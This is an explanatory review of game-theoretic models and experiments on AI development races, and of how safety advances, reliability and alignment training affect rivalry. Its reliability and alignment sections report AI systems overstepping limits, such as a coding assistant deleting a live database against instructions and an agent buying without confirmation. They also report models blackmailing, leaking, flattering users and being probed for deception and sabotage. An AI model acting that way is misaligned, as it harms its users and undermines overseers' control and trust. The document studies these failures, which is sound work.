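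Armstrong and colleagues find that enmity makes a disaster more likely and that adding teams usually does too. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety.

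The model does not include alignment progress, but adapting it shows why the kind of progress matters. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if a new technique halves the speed that teams give up for safety, skimping on safety gains a team less speed, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

Suppose instead that caution slows teams as much as before, but a technique makes skipping precautions less dangerous. The second-placed team becomes more willing to take risks, and the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead. If the technique removes a tenth of the danger at every level of safety, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 64 percent. It peaks at 67 percent when the technique removes a sixth of the danger. At that point the second-placed team could not catch up even by abandoning all safety precautions, so the leader has no reason to take more risk. A technique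 that removes half of the danger cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

### *Safety Not Guaranteed*

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn about a technology as they compete. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level, or it can wait. More knowledge makes a state more capable and also lets it use any given version more safely, whereas in other models safety knowledge advances separately from capability.

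A state is more likely to win the race with a more capable version, but it understands an older version better and can use it more safely. A state at level 2 therefore runs less risk with version 1 than with version 2. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Each state gets 0 if it wins, −*e* if its rival wins, where *e* is enmity, and −1 if either causes a disaster. Because *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

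The paper's charts start with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, each with a 25 percent chance of moving up in each period. Version 1 fails harmlessly half the time, and version 2 does so 5 percent of the time. A state runs a 5 percent risk of disaster if it deploys a version that is one level below its knowledge. The charts vary the risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version a state can build.

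When enmity is 0.3 and that risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy their most powerful version. Between about 17 and 20 percent, in one equilibrium the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, although both would deploy the stronger one if the laggard caught up. Above about 20 percent, a much safer equilibrium appears, in which both states wait and, if the laggard catches up, deploy only the weaker version.

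Solving the model with these numbers gives the overall chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Disaster risk of the most powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

An advance that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 10 percent raises the overall risk from 4 to 11 percent if enmity is 0.3, but lowers it from 27 to 11 percent if enmity is 0.6. At the higher level of enmity, states have more to fear from losing, so they already deploy their most powerful version when it carries a 25 percent risk. They have nothing more dangerous to switch to, so they get the full benefit of the improvement. At the lower level, states had been holding back, and they take on more risk once the most powerful version becomes safer.

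This is why safety gains help more reliably when enmity is high. But enmity itself never lowers the overall risk in the model, and often raises it. Even when enmity is high, a safety gain can increase the overall risk. In the table, lowering a very dangerous technology's risk from 40 to 25 percent more than triples the overall risk.

These figures are best cases because the paper uses the safest equilibrium whenever there is more than one. Two states that could not coordinate on restraint would face more danger, but a safety advance would also have less restraint to undo. Stafford and his co-authors find similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when even level 3 carries some risk, and when more than two states compete.

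The paper's example is autonomous weapons. Major militaries have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Modest safety improvements could convince governments that the weapons are safe enough, even though substantial risks remain. The paper therefore suggests that researchers might sometimes work on making a less powerful system safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one.

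In the model, a laggard is also most dangerous when enmity is high and its weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of winning, because it may gamble before the leader gets further ahead. If it caught up, it could get the same performance with less risk, so a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard with little chance of winning, or little to fear from losing, prefers to wait.

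### How likely is a net rise in risk?

Trager, Stafford and Dafoe also worked with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu on the safety-performance tradeoff model, which they described in a 2022 working paper. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government. The puzzle is why the systems in use several years later are as risky as before.

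Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model, explains the puzzle with a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. After the breakthrough, a company could keep the same performance and be safer. It could also choose a more powerful and riskier system to beat its rivals, and competition can push companies to give up the whole safety gain for more performance.

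That stops when companies reach a "performance boundary", where extra performance is too expensive to pursue. The boundary has the same effect as the ceiling on *x* in the earlier example. Companies that care little about safety may already be there, in which case even a small improvement in safety technology makes them safer. More careful companies can still take more risk, so only a very large improvement is sure to reduce the risk they create. But safety research may also help developers build more powerful systems, which would move the boundary. In that case, Modeling Cooperation expects companies to offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk, though less than they would if they were far from the boundary.

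The model can also produce a net rise in risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls this an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice. It requires a particular formula for deciding who wins and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. The example with an extra loss and the adapted version of *Racing to the Precipice* both assume such an improvement, since even the most reckless choice becomes proportionately safer. Katzke and Futerman warn that a real alignment technique might work on today's systems but fail on much more powerful ones. A developer that knew this would have less reason to move to a riskier system.

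The rise in risk in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is also so sharp partly because states have only a few versions of the technology to choose from, so a state that becomes slightly bolder has to accept much more risk. A state that could make small adjustments might take only enough extra risk to offset part of the safety gain. A partial offset is therefore easier to defend as a general expectation than a net rise in risk, except where states have been holding back a technology that a modest improvement would tempt them to use.

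### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338. Their paper, dated July 2026, cites *Safety Not Guaranteed* as a 2022 technical report, which suggests that the report is still the latest version of that work.

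Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and the players split it if they were level.

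Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

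| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Average setback risk this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference. People in the 10 percent group did choose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others. The effect was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. It was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

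The comparison is also weakened because the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group.

Lower risk may therefore have made people somewhat bolder, but they kept nearly all of the safety gain. Reducing the maximum risk from 90 to 10 percent cut the average setback risk from 50.8 to 6.4 percent. If people had not changed their behaviour, the average would have fallen to 5.6 percent.

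An evolutionary model of the same game, in which players tend to copy successful strategies, predicts a far stronger reaction (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). At the model's main setting, players choose Unsafe 2 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent. That safety improvement would raise the average setback risk from about 2 to 59 percent. The human participants barely reacted to the same change.

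The effect of being behind is less clear than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was significant only in the analysis that also included first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

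In the same analysis, participants facing a maximum risk of 10 percent rather than 90 percent had about 20 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant. Being a step behind had a somewhat larger estimated effect than the lower risk, but only in some situations. The opponent's last move predicted participants' choices more strongly and consistently than either factor. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were more than 80 percent higher if the opponent had just done so.

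These patterns come from exploratory analysis and do not prove cause and effect. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it. Pham and colleagues found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. They also had seven language models play the game. The models' average rates of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 to 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. These differences make language models a poor substitute for human players here.

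The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. In a race between states, a disaster caused by one side's recklessness could also harm a careful rival. If governments react to each other as the participants did, a safety advance that encourages only one of them to speed up could lead the other to follow, even if the other fears a disaster as much as before.

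## Why the speed of safety research matters as well as the level of risk

The models so far mostly take the danger of racing as given and leave out how long safety research takes. But the usual argument for slowing down is that safety research needs time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for example, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic calls for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. How much a developer gains by waiting therefore depends on how fast that work advances in the meantime.

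In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh start from Amodei's proposal and ask when two developers would slow to a safe pace out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to.

### A race against a moving threshold

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time, whereas in the same economists' *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops cannot restart. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g*, where *g* is between 0 and 1. A developer at full speed therefore moves faster than the threshold, and one at speed *g* keeps pace with it.

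There is no danger while the more capable of the two systems is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing does not remove this risk until the threshold rises to the level of the more capable system.

A developer's profits grow at rate *a* with its own capability and shrink at rate *b* with its rival's. Since *a* is larger than *b*, if both advance together, each one's profits grow at a net rate of *a* − *b*.

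Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both developers always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader at the threshold slows to speed *g* while the laggard catches up, and then both move at speed *g*. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine which pattern can be an equilibrium.

| Hazard above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
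| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing only |

If both developers race instead of pacing, each gains 1 − *g* in speed, which adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to its profit growth. This amount is the lower cutoff, and if the hazard is below it, both prefer a joint race to joint pacing. A developer that races alone does at least as well as in a joint race, because the risk is the same and a slower rival takes less of its profit. Below the cutoff, each developer will therefore break any arrangement to pace, and its rival cannot deter it by threatening to race in return.

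To find the upper cutoff, suppose the rival will never slow down. A leader at the threshold can slow to speed *g* until the rival catches up. It loses (1 − *g*)*a* in growth and avoids the hazard for a while. The rival advances at full speed either way, so *b* makes no difference. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*, the leader gains from this brief slowdown, so two developers will not race forever.

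Between the cutoffs, the developers are in a trust dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, a leader with a small head start gets 0.345, measured relative to its initial rate of profit, by racing at once. If it slows until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 when both then race and 0.370 when both then pace, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival paces too.

### Three kinds of advance

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, two successive advances in safety have opposite effects.

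| Situation | Speed of safety research (*g*) | Hazard | Cutoffs | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Overshooting becomes half as deadly | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing only |
| Safety research then speeds up | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing only |

A unit of time here is how long a developer at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. A hazard of 0.9 gives a 59 percent chance of disaster in the first unit of time above the threshold, and 0.45 gives 36 percent. Halving the hazard makes developers safer if they had already been racing, but if they had been pacing, it moves them from no risk into a race that is certain to end in disaster eventually.

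The developers themselves gain very little from that change. At a discount rate of 3, one of the values the paper uses, pacing is worth 0.400 to each of two tied developers, and racing at the lower hazard is worth 0.408. They would accept a disaster for about 2 percent more expected profit, because developers in the model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the harm to everyone else.

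Faster safety research works by reducing how much speed a developer gives up when it paces. At *g* = 0.5, a developer that paces gives up half of its top speed. At *g* = 0.8, it gives up only a fifth, and the value of pacing rises to 0.455. With a constant hazard, the value of racing stays at 0.408.

This effect has a limit if the hazard starts at zero and climbs as developers get further above the threshold. Faster safety research still favours pacing, but it also makes racing less dangerous by slowing the growth of the overshoot. With the same values of *a*, *b* and the discount rate, racing can persist if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of overshoot, however close *g* gets to 1. If the hazard rises by less than 2, only racing can persist.

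A breakthrough could also raise the threshold once without speeding up later research. This would not move the cutoffs, which depend on *g*, but it would change how far above the threshold the developers are. The further above it they are, the longer they would have to pause, and a long pause makes them lose growth and leaves them exposed. With the starting values in the table, tied developers pause only if they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold, and otherwise they keep racing.

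Suppose the states are 0.10 above the threshold. If the threshold jumps by 0.03, they keep racing at the same hazard. A jump of 0.05 brings it close enough to make a pause worthwhile, and safety catches up after 0.1 units of time. A jump of 0.15 puts the threshold above them, so they race safely for 0.1 units of time and then slow to speed *g*.

The larger jumps make pacing possible but don't guarantee it, because at a hazard of 0.9 the developers could also race forever. At a hazard of 0.45, with *g* still 0.5, even the largest jump would only postpone the danger, because the developers would race up to the new threshold and past it.

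### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a calibrated model of three competing companies, or labs, during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

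| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete, but the prize does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs from an illustration in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group. Gan also uses the illustration's 40 percent risk under strict regulation to estimate how productive safety research is. Gan further assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and that racing labs put half of their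 computing power into capability research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest for the prize at the level that produces that split.

The 69 months and 6 percent therefore depend on these inputs, and the calculation starts from the 18 months. These two results are not a forecast of what a government would choose, because the common rule counts only the labs' payoffs and leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

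The racing labs go faster than the common rule would allow because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, roughly a quarter of a percentage point of risk when the risk is small. A lab that counted only a third of the hazard, but had no prize to win, would require a reduction of 0.0075. A racing lab, which also hopes to take the prize, requires 0.083.

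The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the reward then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives every benefit of speed three times its proper weight.

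More safety work helps less than a limit on speed. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, the racing labs would raise capability research to 75 percent and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If they kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance would fall to about 46 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, not to slow the race.

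### Does faster safety research slow a race or speed it up?

Gan's results for more productive safety research seem to contradict those of Fudenberg and Koh.

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Share for capability research when labs race | Risk if the share stays at 50% | Risk at the share labs choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% |
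| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% |

Raising the productivity of safety research from 0.75 to 1 slows the race, as it would in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Further improvements speed it up, and the labs' faster pace cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. More productive research lets each month of delay remove a larger share of the remaining danger, but it also leaves less danger to remove. An improvement therefore makes waiting more useful when research is weak, but gives the labs less reason to wait when research is already productive.

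In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that stay at the threshold face no risk, whereas in Gan's, safety knowledge reduces the danger but never eliminates it. Labs in Gan's model must also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot race to a safe point and then slow down. Faster safety research is therefore more likely to restrain rivals if they can recognise a capability level safe enough to be worth staying at.

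A lower hazard also speeds up the race in Gan's model. If the hazard halved at every level of capability and nothing else changed, the labs would put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 50 percent if the race had stayed at its old speed. The faster race would offset part of the safety gain, as in models of risk compensation.

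### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though they model firms that maximise profit. A state that wants AI mainly for its edge over a rival gains almost nothing when both advance together, so *b* is nearly as large as *a*. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1.9 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 1, and halving the hazard from 0.9 to 0.45 leaves both racing and pacing possible. A contest for relative power could thus be easier to halt by agreement than a contest for profit, because states that advance together take on the risk for almost no gain.

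They would still have to notice if one of them broke the agreement. In a version of the model with hidden progress, a rival sees a new system only after a delay, which gives a cheat time to build a lead. With the values just given and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.70 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.17 when it is 0.45. States with the safer technology would therefore have to detect cheating four times as fast. Raising *g* to 0.8 would let pacing survive any delay. The model assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until its owner deploys it. That is doubtful for states that could use one secretly in intelligence work or weapons design.

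The number of rivals also matters. With two labs instead of three, Gan's race lasts 28 months and carries a 53 percent risk. But being first might be worth more to a state than to a company. If each month of head start counts for twice as much in the contest, three labs finish in 15 months with an 81 percent risk. However, states might value their survival more than a firm values its future profits, which would favour restraint.

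A government can impose a common rule on the firms in its country, but a state can only restrain itself and hope its rivals do the same. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by three political economists in which a company that credibly commits to moving more carefully leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals. When one of three labs almost stops capability research, the others cut the share they devote to it from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would achieve. With only two evenly matched rivals, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down a little, which is mildly encouraging for a contest between two states.

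A government acting alone can slow its own companies only for as long as its lead lasts. AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. It thinks an international agreement could buy years and perhaps decades. In Gan's table, acting alone corresponds to a rule that may add 12 months, which leaves a 47 percent risk, and an agreement corresponds to a rule with no time limit, which leaves 6 percent.

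Whether a one-year delay is long enough depends on the speed of safety research. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator promises to keep the total hazard below about 5 percent a month and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. The hazard from the final system would have to fall by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. If the lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 of the 30 months available.

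If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take about 34 months, and a leading state would have to accept more danger or give up its lead, whatever rule it followed. Faster safety research eases that choice, which is a reason to expect it to stabilise rivalry more than a technique that only makes recklessness less deadly.

### When safety research depends on capability

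Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever developers do. In practice, researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, and may use those models to do the research. A pause in development would then also slow the safety research it is meant to allow time for.

Pausing becomes less attractive if safety progress depends partly on capability progress. Suppose the threshold in the model rises at 0.25 on its own, plus half the speed of the more capable developer. Two developers moving at 0.5 still keep level with it, so pacing is as attractive as before. But during a pause the threshold rises at only 0.25, so it takes twice as long to catch up with the developers, and tied developers will pause only within about 0.03 units of it instead of 0.06. If safety progress came entirely from capability progress, a pause would never close the gap,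 and developers would have to slow down before they overshot the threshold.

Capability gains can also make it better to pause later. Gan calculates that if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge stops applying to later systems, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning of the period to just after month nine. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at the beginning. If only one of those conditions holds, waiting brings almost no benefit.

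AI Futures Project similarly argues that extra time is most valuable late, when more capable AI can help with alignment. But a very late pause can be harmful, because the existing system is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. In Gan's basic scenario, where early knowledge keeps its value, a pause with safety research at its usual share raises the overall risk if it starts after about month 16 of 18. The argument for letting capability advance first therefore concerns when to pause, and it gives rivals no reason to race all the way to the end.

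AI that speeds up both capability and safety research could make racing more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and a hazard of 0.9, suppose the top speed of capability research doubles from 1 to 2 and the speed of safety research doubles from 0.5 to 1. Safety still advances half as fast as capability, but the absolute gap between their speeds has doubled, and so have the cutoffs, to 1 and 2. The hazard is now below both cutoffs, so only racing can last. A racer gains twice as much per unit of time for the same risk. Better tools would favour pacing only if they narrowed the gap between the two speeds.

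Work on safety can also advance capability directly. AI Futures Project models a rule that reserves 25 percent of computing power for published safety research and leaves 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that the safety work contributes as much to capability as another 5 percent would, which doubles the effective resources for capability. The publication requirement is meant to make companies less tempted to disguise capability research as safety research, since a company would pay for the work and its competitors would share the results. Publication would also give those results to rival states.

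How a rival sees the extra computing power depends partly on where it comes from. If a lab takes it from capability research, the lab falls behind. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a lab takes it from customers instead and does more of the safety work early, so every capability still arrives on schedule. Giving up the equivalent of about two months of customer services, at the period's average level, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That calculation is for a single regulated lab whose speed does not change. Competing labs would probably lose part of this reduction by speeding up, as they do when Gan raises the safety share for all of them.

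## How reliability widens the use of AI in business and in the military

Progress in alignment and reliability also affects a race by giving AI more users. Once errors become rare, a company may trust AI with its accounts, and an army may trust it with its air defences, where neither would have done so before. New users bring in money that developers can spend on the next system. Better alignment therefore makes the prize larger, whereas most race models treat the prize as fixed.

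### What unreliability prevents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people around the world. The paper's examples of such failures include an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without its user's confirmation. In the paper's tests of 15 models released over two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

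A business can use an unreliable AI system for tasks on which mistakes cost little. Suppose it saves $10 each time it gives a task to AI instead of a person. If the AI makes a mistake 2 percent of the time, the business gains by delegating any task on which a mistake costs less than $500. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the limit rises to $5,000. The business then makes fewer mistakes on its old tasks, but it also delegates tasks on which a mistake costs more.

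Gains in reliability matter more for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and fails when any step fails, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task 36 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it completes the task 90 percent of the time. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore open a market suddenly.

### How human feedback made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding it for answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to align AI, and it also made language models much easier to sell.

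*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3 using human feedback. GPT-3 often ignored what users wanted because it had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different goal from following instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

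Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85 percent of the time when both had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

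The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed much of this loss by mixing in original text-prediction training. Most customers still gained overall, because the aligned model was the better product. A developer in that position will adopt an alignment technique even if it has no concern about safety, and will have more to gain from the next model.

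### Did human-feedback training speed up the race?

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people who worry about AI risk think this work did more harm than good by making AI profitable sooner. Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post whose comments contain a long argument with a critic.

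Christiano's main defence is that human feedback did not matter much to AI companies' revenue at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He guesses that the work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano also thinks that withholding the technique would have had drawbacks, because people would have underestimated AI's abilities for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they recognized them. Researchers need a basic method that works before they can study how it fails, and Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous. But he does not count every improvement in human-feedback training as progress in alignment. He thinks a project is justified only if it addresses a real alignment failure.

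The critic attributes most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, and argues that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The critic guesses that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so the increase would be 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and estimated that it would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic replied that the extra investment was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence.

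The evidence on how much human feedback itself contributed is mixed. The critic points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically and apparently had only imitation training, though this was an outsider's guess. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with human feedback and one without, that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter thought ChatGPT became popular because it was free and had a convenient chat window. InstructGPT's 85 percent result does not show how much human feedback contributed, because InstructGPT was trained with both imitation and human feedback, and GPT-3 with neither.

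The estimates of weeks and dollars are all guesses. They also measure the wrong thing for a question about rivalry, because speeding up AI by a few weeks may leave competitors roughly where they were. A popular product can have a larger effect by attracting new competitors or convincing existing ones that winning is worth more. The critic allows for a small chance that ChatGPT had this effect on a large scale, and Christiano agrees that more people entering the field may matter more than the change in timing.

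### How far safety and capability overlap

If alignment improved automatically with capability, developers competing to build more capable models would also make them better aligned. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of models. They gave each model a general capability score based on standard tests, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

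In the paper, many supposed safety tests correlated with capability about as closely as capability tests correlated with each other, which was 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. But more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Newer research also finds both patterns. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where behaving well had a downside, such as having to admit an error. Models that did well in one kind of scenario tended to do well in others, and a model's general score correlated with its capability at 0.72. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), however, found that in fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information, models that scored higher on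 knowledge tests did so more often.

| Good behaviour measured | Study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | Ren and colleagues | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Ren and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Behaving well under pressure, overall | Petrova and Burden | 0.72 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Wang and colleagues | −0.44 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | Ren and colleagues | −0.50 |
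| Resisting the urge to flatter users | Ren and colleagues | −0.67 |

The studies used different models and measures of capability, so small differences between the figures mean little. The positive result from Petrova and Burden is also hard to interpret. Easy questions alone can't explain it, because their scenarios include deception and resistance to shutdown. But the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on alignment, in which case that spending, rather than capability, would explain why the models behave well.

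Alignment scores seem to measure something besides capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 paper, removed the part of each score that capability could predict and found that the remaining parts still shared a weaker pattern. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 tests, finds that tests of the same capability rank models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept often do not. A buyer may therefore learn little from one safety score about how a model would do on another safety test.

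Even reliability scores can partly measure capability. The overall score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives a third of its weight to the Brier score, which compares a system's confidence in its answers with whether they were right. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy across chat models on one test. If the same is true of AI agents, rising accuracy should have raised the reliability score, which makes that score's slow improvement more striking.

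### Do buyers reward alignment?

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), the policy analyst Will Rinehart argues that competition has already improved alignment, because companies under pressure to release new models have had strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, an AI auditor that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A separate model scores the results, which gives developers a score to improve. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became much better aligned by this measure during 2025, though xAI was an exception. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

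A similar argument applies to states. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. On this view, a state that wants power has to solve alignment first.

These arguments give good reasons to expect competitors to invest in alignment, but they do not show that success would leave every restraint on deployment in place. If a misaligned system is useless to an army, the army has a reason not to deploy it, and alignment removes that reason. The missile comparison implies that an arms race in usable weapons begins when alignment works. Competition can therefore produce better alignment and faster deployment at the same time.

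Whether wider use is dangerous depends on which failures buyers notice. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous failure on each task. A customer who gives it 10,000 tasks a year has only a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure in that time, and will probably be satisfied. If all customers together give it a billion tasks, about 1,000 failures will occur. Customers also have less reason to pay to prevent failures that mainly harm other people.

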